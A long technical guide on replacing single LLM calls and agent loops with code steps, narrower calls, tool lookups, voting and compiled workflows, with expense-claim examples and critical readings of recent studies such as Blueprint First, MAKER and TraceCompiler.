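A model that can run code repeatedly can look at the results and correct itself. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports that standard models with this ability and some examples to learn from could beat the corresponding reasoning models across eight tasks. Running code also makes the work easier to inspect. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that when a model reasons purely in text, the surrounding program can do little to verify or store the intermediate results.

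### Narrower calls and lost context

A narrower model call suits a step whose input varies in wording but whose output is small, such as a date or a category. It can interpret phrases like "I bought it the day after Boxing Day", which a developer is unlikely to write a rule for, and a person can quickly check its answer. It may also be cheaper because its prompt is shorter.

The developer may remove something the call needed. Suppose an employee writes "taxi on Thursday, £18" in an email sent on Monday 9 March. If the call receives only that line, it can't work out that Thursday was 5 March. Two calls can also interpret the same text differently, so one might return the date of a trip and the other the amount of a booking made a month earlier.

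In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a general rule for passing context between calls. A running call receives the full context of the call that started it, the call that started that one, and so on. When a call finishes, only a short summary of its work remains in context. Prompts therefore grow with the depth of the nesting rather than with the total number of steps, and the program keeps the complete record for debugging.

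Passing on a summary saves a lot of text, but a later step can't recover what the summary left out. If a call summarises a hotel bill as "two nights, £240" and omits that one night was a personal holiday, the step that approves the claim will pay for both. The developer can reduce this risk by having each call return its answer and the sentence that supports it, and by allowing "not stated" as a reply. Without that option, the model may invent a missing detail, such as a date.

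### Tools and the errors they add

A tool can supply a fact the model never learned or do a calculation the model does badly. But the program may send the wrong query, the tool may return something irrelevant, or the model may misread a good result. A web search usually carries all three risks. The lookup in the refund program avoids most of them because it sends an exact order number and gets one date back.

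Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how often web search improves a model's answers and how often it makes them worse. They asked models to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, with and without search. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave poor or middling descriptions of 350 of them. Searching improved 44% of these, but it also worsened 32% of the 150 descriptions that were already good.

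Calling an exact tool more often can make a model less accurate. On maths problems with large numbers, the small model Llama 3.2 3B called a calculator for 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When Wu and colleagues limited calculator use to 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. The calculator worked correctly, but the model often failed to use it properly. A tool call in the trace therefore doesn't prove that the answer came from the tool, and a developer needs to read the query and the result as well.

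### Whether models choose well for themselves

The developer can offer the model a tool and let the model decide when to call it, instead of choosing in advance. Wu and colleagues tested this on the same 500 entities. The scores in the table measure factual accuracy from 0 to 1, and the percentages show how often the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choices in hindsight |
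|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Llama searched every time. Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it a great deal. GPT-5.5 used search on about a third of the entities and gained nothing overall.

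The last column makes the models' choices look somewhat worse than they are. It uses the better of two answers to each question, so ordinary variation between answers would raise it even if search were useless. The scores came from a model judge and had only a limited check against human judgements.

Other studies from 2026 found similar problems, and no simple correction for them:

- In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), telling models to use tools "only if necessary" produced almost the same behaviour as a neutral prompt.
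- In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B made a needless call in 38.2% of arithmetic cases. On factual questions it more often made the opposite mistake, failing to call a tool it needed in 17.9% of cases.
- *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) offered models only irrelevant tools. The best models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the error rate for open models reached 37.5%.

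Wu and colleagues had some success with a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model needs help. It raised Mistral's score on the entity task from 0.70 to 0.79, but lowered its score on the large-number maths problems from 0.51 to 0.43, because a model can need help that the tool doesn't provide. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't normally give.

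For a single step, the developer can often avoid the problem. If the step always needs the fact, the program should fetch it every time. If the step needs it only sometimes, code may be able to tell when, for instance by checking whether a form field is blank. If only the model can judge, the developer can run the development cases with the tool always called, never called, and called when the model chooses, then keep whichever setting works best.

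### Mixed forms

Many good replacements combine a model with code. Most often, the model extracts a few fields from text that can be worded in many ways, and code makes the decision, as in the first three-step refund program. This keeps the decision rule readable.

The model can also write a single function that people review, test and reuse, whereas a program-aided model writes a new program for every question. Qiu and colleagues report on 53 workflows that people and models wrote together at Alibaba. Within five rounds of dialogue, more than 90% had code that compiled, passed its checks on a trial task and had a reviewer's approval. The rest either needed control flow that the framework didn't yet offer or had contradictory business rules that their owners had to resolve first.

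Finally, code can validate what a model returns. It can check that a date exists, that a quoted sentence occurs in the receipt, and that the items add up to the total. If a check fails, the program can ask the model again or send the case to a person. Qi and colleagues note that forcing a model's output into a fixed format guarantees only its form. "5 March" can be a valid date and still be the wrong one, so the most useful checks compare the output with other information in the case.

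Such checks also matter when an earlier step returns nothing. Qiu and colleagues removed a check from a program that diagnoses memory failures in servers. The check had stopped the run when there was no usable evidence. Without it, the model received an empty record and invented an explanation.

### Who decides what happens next

These choices concern what happens inside a step. The developer also has to choose the control flow, which determines what runs next, how often each step repeats and when the program stops. Code can fix the order in advance, or a model can choose each action as it goes.

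Qiu and colleagues' "Blueprint First, Model Second" design turns an expert's procedure into ordinary source code. The code determines every branch and calls the model only for limited jobs, such as explaining an error log. They tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an itinerary must meet the traveller's stated requirements, such as a budget, and follow commonsense rules, such as returning to the home city and not visiting a restaurant twice. All three systems below used Claude Sonnet 4.

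| System | What controls the order of steps | All commonsense rules met | All stated requirements met | Everything met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One model in a loop | 16.5% | 39.1% | 10.4% |
| ATLAS | Several model-driven agents | 31.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| Blueprint | Code | 54.4% | 38.9% | 35.6% |

The blueprint's gain came from the commonsense rules, which Qiu and colleagues had written into the code. It did no better than the other systems on the stated requirements, which they had mostly left to the model.

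To test whether the blueprint did better only because it contained more rules, Qiu and colleagues put all of its rules into the other systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. ATLAS then scored 24.5 and ReAct 17.0, while the blueprint scored 37.2. This suggests that it matters whether code enforces a rule or a model only receives it as an instruction.

The size of the advantage is doubtful, though, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. The blueprint supposedly broke commonsense rules only 11 times in 1,000 plans, yet nearly half of its plans broke at least one. The results are supposed to come from TravelPlanner's 1,000 test tasks, but the blueprint's three pass rates are exactly 98, 70 and 64 out of 180, the size of the validation set. If they came from the validation set, ATLAS and the blueprint may have faced different tasks. The 37.2 is supposed to be the average share of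 rules that a plan satisfied, but the main results put that share at about 71%. The advantage also varied with the model. On five-day trips, it was 18.5 points over the best alternative tested with GPT-5.2, but only 5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The case for code is strongest when an action is dangerous or irreversible. Alibaba's server program sometimes has to copy a server's memory, which briefly freezes the server. Before Qiu and colleagues added a check, about six times a quarter the program did this to servers that were still handling customer traffic. The check now blocks the copy until other servers have taken over the traffic, and these incidents have fallen to zero. A developer could instead prompt a model to be careful, but the prompt couldn't block the copy.

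*LLM-as-Code* argues more broadly for the same arrangement. If a model runs the loop for summarising eight web pages, it may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, whereas a three-line loop in code visits each page once. Small error rates also compound. A model that chooses the right next action 99% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of making 50 correct choices in a row. This estimate is too pessimistic for tasks where the model can notice a mistake and recover, but reasonable for those where it can't.

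Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of the tasks in at most 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps, and the best competing system scored 80.4%. The test covered only three of the benchmark's domains: the Chrome browser, the operating system and tasks across several applications. Qi and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the same prompts and tools but let the model control the order of steps, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from the control flow.

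Both groups accept that a model should direct the work when nobody knows the steps in advance. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated experiments, the blueprint and the model-driven system it was compared with both failed at several kinds of task that required real discovery, such as those about plant genetics. A developer can often compromise by letting the model choose from a list of next steps while code limits the number of rounds and checks any action with serious consequences before it runs.

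### Eighteen wrong expense claims

In this invented example, a company uses a single model call to approve or refuse its employees' expense claims. In June, the company extended the time limit for submitting a claim from 30 days to 60. The call gets 82 of 100 development claims right. The developer reads the 18 failures and finds one main cause for each.

| Cause | Wrong claims | Replacement | Most it can add |
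|---|---|---|---|
| Counted the days wrongly | 9 | Code step | 9 points |
| Misread the date of the expense | 5 | Narrower call, with a check in code | 5 points |
| Applied the wrong deadline | 4 | Lookup of the deadline in force | 4 points |

The rule for counting days is easy to write down, and only the values of its inputs vary, so it belongs in code. One short function that she has tested is enough. She shouldn't have the model write a new date program for each claim, because GPT-4o did this badly.

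The dates are in emails and receipts, so their wording varies and a model has to read them. She adds a narrower call that returns the date of the expense and the text it came from. Code then checks that this text occurs in the claim and that the expense isn't dated after the claim. If a date like 03/04 could mean two different days, the program asks the employee.

All four deadline errors involved expenses from before June. The prompt contained only the new deadline, so the model approved claims that were too late under the old one. The old deadline is in the company's policy records, so the program can look up the deadline that applied on the date of each expense.

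If every replacement worked perfectly and the 82 correct claims stayed correct, accuracy would rise from 82% to 91% with the code step, to 96% after adding the date call and to 100% after adding the lookup. The error shares behind these gains are rough estimates. By the Wilson interval, 9 errors in 100 claims are consistent with a true error rate of about 5% to 16%, and 4 errors with about 2% to 10%.

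The actual gain will probably be smaller because the code and the lookup both depend on the new date call. That call reads all 100 claims, including the 95 whose dates the old call apparently read correctly. Suppose it misreads 4 dates, and 2 of these change a decision because the expense is close to its deadline. The program then gets 98 claims right, a gain of 16 points. If 10 misread dates change a decision, it gets 90 right and gains only 8 points. If more than 18 change a decision, the new program is worse than the single call.

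The most frequent error isn't necessarily the most expensive. If all nine counting errors were wrong refusals, and each cost £10 in staff time when the employee complained, they cost £90 in total. If the four late claims the company paid averaged £150, they cost £600, and the money may be hard to get back. So the developer could start by adding the old deadline to the existing prompt, which takes a few minutes and might fix all four. If the company handles only a hundred claims a year, that change and a clerk who checks the refusals may be all it needs.

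## Making the replacement and testing the whole program

Suppose the company in the expense example handles enough claims to justify the full repair. The developer starts with the new call that reads the date of each expense. Before writing its prompt, she writes a contract that states what the step receives, what it returns and what it may assume.

| Part of the contract | Date call |
|---|---|
| Input | The whole claim, including the date on which the employee sent it |
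| Output | One date in a fixed format and the sentence it came from, or "not stated", or "ambiguous" |
| May assume | Each claim covers one expense |
| May not assume | The first date in the text is the right one, or the day comes before the month |

Code can check the format of the output, but an output in the right format may still be incomplete. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes programs that turn a written request into a design for an optical chip. In one version, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared the work of identifying the components and their connections. GPT-4o's output caused 46% of the failures at that stage, partly because it left components out. A list with a missing component can still pass a format check, so the contract should also state what the list has to contain.

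### Tests from recorded traces

The developer has traces of 100 development claims. The old call misread the date in 5 of them and apparently read it correctly in the other 95. Because that call was opaque, the traces don't show the date separately, so someone has to write down the correct date for each claim. Each claim then becomes a test with a recorded input and an expected output.

Running the new call on the 5 failures shows whether it fixes the known fault, and running it on the 95 successes shows whether it introduces new ones. Suppose it misreads 2% of the dates that the old call got right. Testing 20 of the successes would catch at least one of these errors only a third of the time, but testing all 95 would catch one 85% of the time. The calls are cheap, so she runs every case and keeps them all as regression tests, which check that later changes haven't broken something that used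 to work.

She can test the code around the call with a mock, which returns a fixed reply without calling the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends mocks because they are fast, free and repeatable. For example, she could have a mock return "31 February" and check that the code rejects it.

A test can replace too much of the program, though. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that replays some steps from a recording and runs the others live with new code. In one of the paper's six test incidents, an agent asked to trade about $1,000 of shares instead sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The fix was a limit on order size. If the test replays the order step, the new code never runs, so the test fails with or without the fix. If the test replays only the model call before the order step and runs the order step live, it fails on the old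 code and passes on the new. The same happened in all six incidents.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired code, such as altering a comparison, to see which ones the tests would catch. The tests caught 51. Another 110 did not change the decision on the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have caught them, and 31 changed only details that the tests ignored. One recording therefore protects against little more than the failure it captured, so the developer still has to test edge cases separately. The study is small, and it used simulated models and incidents that Chawla and Koul wrote alongside the tests.

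Once the step passes its own tests, the developer reruns the whole program on all the development claims. If nothing else has changed since she recorded traces of the old version, she can use them as the baseline. *AgentAssay* (2026) estimates that this halves the cost of new runs. She compares the two versions claim by claim and reads the trace of every claim that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

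### When a better step makes the program worse

Later steps may depend on an earlier step's mistakes. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that captioned photographs. One component listed words for what was in the picture, another turned the words into possible captions without seeing the picture, and a third chose the best caption. Nushi and colleagues used oracle substitution, paying people to correct each component's output.

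A correct list of words was of limited use when the next component couldn't handle it. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the list wrongly included "computer". Removing the word made the caption worse, because the component that writes captions treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and mentioned a person instead. Across 1,000 pictures, correcting the words for activities changed the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Correcting all three components raised it to 86.9%.

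Retraining the later components may not solve this. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can worsen the models that use its output, even after developers retrain them. Similarly, *ADOPT* (2025) points out that prompts that work well separately may work poorly together.

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested this on a customer-service program that used separate model calls to rewrite the request, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. Oracle substitution showed that the tool-choosing call did the most damage. Yoon and Kim added five of that call's worst errors to its prompt, each with the correct answer. The program then performed worse with two of the three models tested, and its performance barely changed with the third. Adding corrections to the call that rewrote the request worked better with all three.

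They suggest that the later steps had adapted to the tool-choosing call's usual errors. This seems doubtful, because giving the later steps the correct tool choice greatly improved the results with both models they tried it on. One of the two models that did worse had also received corrections of a different model's errors. The five examples may instead have led the call to make worse choices. In either case, a developer who patched the step at fault without rerunning the program would have missed the drop in performance.

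### What later steps can no longer see

Splitting a call can also remove information that a later step needs. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this loss with 21 open models on maths problems. They ran the same sequence of calls twice, once giving each step only the previous step's output and once also giving it the original problem.

With Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, a four-step program solved 15.0% of the problems in a standard set when the later steps couldn't see the original problem and 55.5% when they could. A single call solved 79.5%. In a separate test, adding the problem with nearly all its words blanked out didn't help, so longer prompts don't explain why seeing the problem did.

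Much of the loss from hiding the problem from later steps depended on the wording of one instruction. In a three-step version, the score fell by 36.5 points when one call had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", but by 7.0 points when the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them". Suppose an adult ticket costs £12, a child's ticket costs £5 less, and the question is what one of each costs. A later step that receives only "£12, £5, total cost" may answer £17 instead of £19. A contract for the listing step should therefore require the relationships as well as the numbers.

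If the developer can show the original input to only one other step, she should choose the step after the one that drops information. On all seven models tested, this worked better than showing it to the step before. With Gemma 3 12B, it recovered 23.5 of the 25 recoverable points, while showing the input to the earlier step lost another 2.5 points.

Bu and colleagues tested models of up to 24 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may lose less accuracy. But the newer Gemma 4 12B still lost 37 points. When a single call clearly beat the split program, restoring the problem to every step typically closed only 63% of the gap. Splitting reasoning that the model already does well in one call can therefore reduce accuracy even if every step includes the problem.

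### Multiplying errors and taking votes

If a program has five steps that are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong, the program is right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Each step would have to be right about 96% of the time to match the original expense call's 82%. Real programs can do better because some errors, such as a date that is off by one day, rarely affect the result.

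The developer can reduce errors by running a step several times and taking the majority answer. With three independent tries at 90%, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Voting three times on each of the five steps would raise the program from 77% to about 96%, at three times the cost.

These gains shrink quickly if the tries make the same mistakes. Suppose the date call always misreads the same 8 claims in every 100 and makes occasional random errors on the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. Three votes remove nearly all the random errors but none of the 8, so accuracy rises only to about 92%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as votes are added, accuracy levels off at the share of cases where the right answer is the model's most common one.

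A rough formula gives the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applied this formula to competition maths and found that giving each try a different strategy didn't solve the problem.

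Using different models may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

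Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one try to the next. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier gain of 17.9 points from voting on school maths problems. The developer can check whether her step's wrong answers vary by running it several times on her development cases and counting how often each case fails.

### A million steps without an error

MAKER, a system built to solve the Towers of Hanoi, is the most extreme use of small steps and voting so far (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

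MAKER makes a separate decision for each move. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of accepting the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

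The table shows this formula's results for a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the error rate that Meyerson and colleagues observed in short replies.

| Required lead (k) | Chance that one move is right | Chance that all 1,048,575 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 99.9999% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9999999% | 99.9% |

MAKER completed the puzzle without an error using the small model GPT-4.1 mini and a lead of 3 votes. It also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When badly formatted replies were repaired instead, there were more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

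Several features of the task made this possible:

- The prompt supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- The position of the disks and the previous move were all the context that the next step needed.
- The moves were so alike that a sample with known answers could predict the error rate and cost of the full run.
- Each position had one right move under the strategy, so code could count votes by exact match.
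- Errors were mostly random. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong twice.

The last condition didn't hold perfectly, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. Few business tasks meet all five conditions. For example, two good refund letters almost never match word for word, and a confusing receipt may make every vote wrong. A step that meets all five can often be written as ordinary code. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and say they chose it to test long chains of model calls.

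### Seven versions of Ought's program

Ought's work on participant flow (how people move through a clinical trial) shows what happened when developers added one change at a time. For each paper, the program had to name the trials and their arms, then describe treatment adherence in each arm. Ought later ran some versions on its third task, 100 questions about language-processing papers from the QASPER dataset. Every version listed below the baseline in this table includes the better selection step.

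| Version | Trials (n = 50) | Arms (n = 50) | Adherence (n = 135) | QASPER (n = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 55% | 53% | 38% |
| Better selection | 55% | 78% | 61% | 55% |
| With pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% | 53% |
| With added context | 65% | 75% | 54% | Not tested |
| With examples for selection | 65% | 72% | 55% | Not tested |
| With examples for selection and pruning | 55% | 56% | 58% | Not tested |
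| With examples for answering | 70% | 86% | 70% | 69% |

Better selection could pass several paragraphs to the answering step instead of one. For adherence, it raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%, but the final score rose by only 8 points because the answering step had its own faults.

Pruning was an extra step that processed all the selected paragraphs together and kept only those it classified as necessary. When naming trials, it discarded many irrelevant paragraphs but also some useful ones, reducing the share of relevant paragraphs found from 77% to 54%. The combined score for paragraph selection still improved, and so did the final answers. But on the adherence task, pruning lowered the final score from 61% to 54%. A developer who judged pruning only by its paragraph score on the first task might have kept it for every task.

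Another step added context from earlier paragraphs in square brackets, so that each paragraph would make sense alone. Reppert and colleagues compare the results with the original baseline and show that naming arms improved from 55% to 75%. But better selection alone had already reached 78%, so the added context may have done slight harm. A new change should be compared with the version immediately before it.

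The last improvement came from adding worked examples to the answering prompt. Each contained a question, a supporting paragraph and an expert's answer. Ought chose them at random from the development set. They showed the model how much detail to give, such as including figures as well as "compliance was good". The adherence score rose from 61% to 70%. The same kind of examples lowered the score when Ought put them in the selection prompt instead. Showing only good answers worked better than adding paragraphs that supposedly contained no answer, because many of those did contain one.

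The best version still had only two stages, selection and answering. The largest late gain came from examples, and both attempts to divide the work further lowered the adherence score. Neighbouring versions differ by only about ten adherence answers, so some of the differences may be chance, and Ought compared all seven versions on the same test set. The QASPER result makes the overall improvement more convincing. With examples from the new subject, the same program raised accuracy on QASPER from 38% to 69%, and the four versions tested ranked in the same order as on adherence.

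### Accepting or reverting the change

The developer should keep a change only if she can answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Does the new step meet its contract and pass its tests, including those built from earlier successes?
2. Does the whole program beat the previous version on the development cases by more than the usual variation between runs? An equal score is enough if the new step is cheaper or easier to check.
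3. Has she read every case that went from right to wrong, and do the new errors cost less than the ones she removed?
4. Do the later steps still receive all the information they need?
5. Are the extra cost and delay acceptable, including any votes and longer prompts?

Otherwise, she should restore the old step but keep the new tests. If the traces show that a later step mishandled a correct output, she can repair that step and try the change again.

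## Turning repeated agent runs into fixed workflows

The repairs so far began with a program that gave wrong answers, but a developer can also begin with an agent that usually succeeds. Because an agent chooses its own steps, its traces already show one way to divide the task. If the agent gets the same kind of request every day, the company pays for the model to work out those steps again each time. The developer can instead find the steps that recur and move them into code.

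*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) gives the example of an office agent that often searches for an employee and then fetches one of that person's documents. After the search, the program sends the result to the model, which generates the call to fetch the document. A single tool that does both steps removes the model call between them.

### Promotion and demotion at Microsoft Azure

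*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) applies this idea to whole tasks. Malik, who works on Microsoft Azure's networking, describes an agent system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. The system keeps a playbook for each recurring kind of incident, and a playbook can run in three ways.

| Playbook | What the model does | Tokens per run | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
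| Agent-run | Chooses the steps, with human approval for any change | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 50% |
| Hybrid | Interprets, classifies or summarises at fixed points | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 90% |
| Deterministic | Nothing | 0 | 100% |

Each new kind of incident goes to the agent first. When the agent resolves it, the system turns the trace into a template. The system lists the tool calls in order and identifies which calls depend on others and which conditions determined each branch. It replaces details such as device names and times with parameters, and keeps the steps that required a person's approval.

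The template becomes a hybrid playbook after at least 10 successful runs with no safety violations. At least 90% of the runs must have followed the same sequence of actions, there must be no recent human overrides of the agent, and the new playbook must pass tests generated from the successful traces. Code then replaces the steps where the model always gave the same classification. A narrower model call replaces the steps where the model's reasoning varied but the result was stable.

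To become deterministic, the playbook needs at least 50 successful hybrid runs in which the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent. The rule that replaces the model must cover every input variation seen so far, the tests must pass without the model, and a person must review the code. Malik bases promotion on the playbook's own record, so a company can't promote a playbook just because it has bought a better model.

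The system also automatically demotes a playbook that fails, violates a safety rule or stops passing its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a deterministic playbook could no longer parse it. The system moved the playbook back to hybrid so the model could read the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

After eight months, 45% of runs were deterministic, about 30% were hybrid and 25% still used the full agent. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%, while the number of incidents had roughly doubled.

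These figures are consistent. A hybrid run uses about a tenth of the tokens of an agent run, so the new mix should cost about 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.28 of the original, a saving of 72%. This assumes that the incidents now handled by code used to cost as much as the rest. If they were cheaper, something else must have contributed to the saving, such as lower model prices. The same calculation suggests that almost 90% of the remaining cost comes from the quarter of runs that still use the agent, so turning more hybrid playbooks into code would save little.

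This is one author's report on one organisation's system, and Malik didn't compare it with similar incidents left to the agent. Malik also reports that the platform resolves over 90% of common incident categories without a person. A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), makes much the same claim, but it has the same author, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Malik argues that every promotion preserves or improves safety, because people can check deterministic code before it runs and reproduce its behavior afterwards. This makes mistakes easier to find, but not necessarily less common. If the rule is wrong, the playbook will repeat the same mistake on every incident that matches the rule.

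### How much fifty clean runs can prove

With one classification per run, 50 runs can meet the 99% requirement only if there are no disagreements at all, since 49 out of 50 is 98%. That sounds strict, but a rule can pass by luck. If the rule and the model would disagree on a share p of all incidents, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

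p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Disagreement rate still possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples. Fifty clean runs are consistent with a disagreement on one incident in 17, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The threshold for hybrid playbooks is even looser. If 9 of 10 runs follow the same sequence of actions, the true share could be as low as 61%.

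A playbook may also get many attempts. A rule that disagrees with the model 5% of the time has only an 8% chance of agreeing with it throughout a given set of 50 runs. But if the count restarts after each disagreement, the rule will reach 50 agreements in a row after about 240 runs on average. For a common incident on a busy network, that could take a few days.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future ones. Fifty alerts from the same outage show little more than one alert would. A rule can also agree with the model on every run and still be wrong, if the model misclassifies a certain fault every time.

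A 6% rate may be fine for a playbook that chooses which engineer to notify, but too high for one that restarts equipment. Common incidents reach 300 runs quickly. An incident that happens once a week would need almost six years, so the team might do better to leave that playbook as a hybrid. The team can also promote a playbook but keep running the model on a sample of incidents to compare its classifications with the rule's.

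Nobody could have predicted the firmware update from earlier runs, however many there were, so demotion matters as much as the thresholds. But demotion only works if a person or program detects the failure. The parser in Malik's example broke visibly. If the update had instead swapped two columns of numbers, the parser might have read the wrong column without raising an error, and the playbook would have kept running.

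### Compiling runs with TraceCompiler

Malik's thresholds mostly count successes. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, ask for a different kind of evidence, about where each value in a tool call came from. Their system can work from as few as three runs. Its first version is a set of written instructions that a capable model follows as it reads the traces:

1. **Group the runs.** The system compares requests, reasoning and tool calls, and puts runs of the same task together. When in doubt it keeps them apart, because two groups for one task produce two usable workflows, while a group that mixes tasks produces a bad one.
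2. **Remove the waste.** This includes failed attempts, searches through a tool's documentation and lookups whose results the agent never used. Counting repeated calls isn't enough to identify waste. Seven searches for seven songs are real work, seven attempts at one search are retries, and the same search on pages 0, 1 and 2 is a loop.
3. **Find the dependencies.** A call depends on an earlier one only if it uses a value that must have come from there. The system therefore considers other possible sources, such as the user's request, a default setting or another call. If one of them is plausible, it marks the dependency as "suspected" and doesn't use it to fix the order of steps.
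4. **Classify each argument.** An argument can be a constant, something the user supplied, a copy of an earlier output, a value that code can compute from one, or a choice that needs a model. A password may be constant, but the token that a login returns can expire, so the workflow has to copy it from the login call.
5. **Build the workflow and check it.** Only the arguments that need judgement keep a model call. If the traces leave an irreversible action ambiguous, the system builds nothing.

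A new request goes to a compiled workflow only if it closely matches the workflow's task. Otherwise, the ordinary agent handles it. A missed match leads to one more agent run, whereas a false match could lead the workflow to run the wrong procedure. El Yadouni and Li haven't measured how often either happens.

They compiled two tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated versions of everyday apps. In the first, an agent had requested money through the payment app Venmo three times, using 34 calls in total. About half of these calls only looked up how the tools worked. The compiled workflow needed 11 calls for the same three requests, assuming the user was already logged in.

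One model call remained. In two runs the agent had found the other person in the user's Venmo friends, and in the third it had used the phone's contacts. Nothing in the traces explained the choice, so the system left it to a model.

Across all 56 recurring tasks in the AppWorld traces, documentation lookups and exact repeats made up 51% of the calls in the median task, so the Venmo case doesn't seem unusually wasteful. Some of the repeats may have been useful, such as checking a record again after changing it. El Yadouni and Li didn't measure what compiling costs, so they make no claim about net savings.

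The system refused to compile the second task, which was to apply the songs on a to-do list to a Spotify playlist. In all three runs, the agent read the instructions for both adding and removing songs, but no recorded call showed which it then did. A workflow that took the wrong action would damage the user's playlist. The refusal was sensible, but the ambiguity came partly from the logs, which used one action name for viewing, adding and removing songs and left out the song identifiers. More complete logs might have shown what the agent did.

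### Running the workflow on withheld requests

El Yadouni and Li also executed the Venmo workflow on each of the three requests, allowing it only the ways of finding a person that the other two runs had used. AppWorld checks the result of each request with seven tests.

The workflow passed all seven tests on two of the requests. For the third, the person wasn't among the user's Venmo friends, and both of the other runs had used only the friends list. The workflow stopped without requesting any money, which was the right behaviour but accounts for all six failed tests. In total, it passed 15 out of 21.

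This is very little evidence about how often compiled workflows are correct, because it covers only one task and three requests. El Yadouni and Li had no software that could run a compiled workflow, so they translated it by hand into calls to the simulator. They also replaced the residual model call with rules they had written for this task. The result of 15 out of 21 therefore depends on their manual work as well as on the system.

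### Data flow against the order of calls

El Yadouni and Li tested TraceCompiler's dependency rule more thoroughly than its other parts. They used 3,350 computer-generated travel conversations from the T1 dataset, in which 15,775 true dependencies are known from the plans behind the conversations. Precision is the share of reported dependencies that are real, and recall is the share of real dependencies that a method finds.

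| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Link every pair of consecutive calls | 0.584 | 0.908 |
| Link consecutive calls that often recur together | 0.617 | 0.842 |
| Trace each value to its most recent possible source | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| Trace each value to a random possible source | 0.403 | 0.440 |
| Trace a value only if it has one possible source | 1.000 | 0.071 |

In more than 40% of pairs of consecutive calls, the second call didn't depend on the first. A developer who copied the agent's sequence into code would make many steps wait unnecessarily for earlier ones. Looking for recurring pairs hardly helps find the real dependencies, because an agent can repeatedly make two unrelated calls in the same order.

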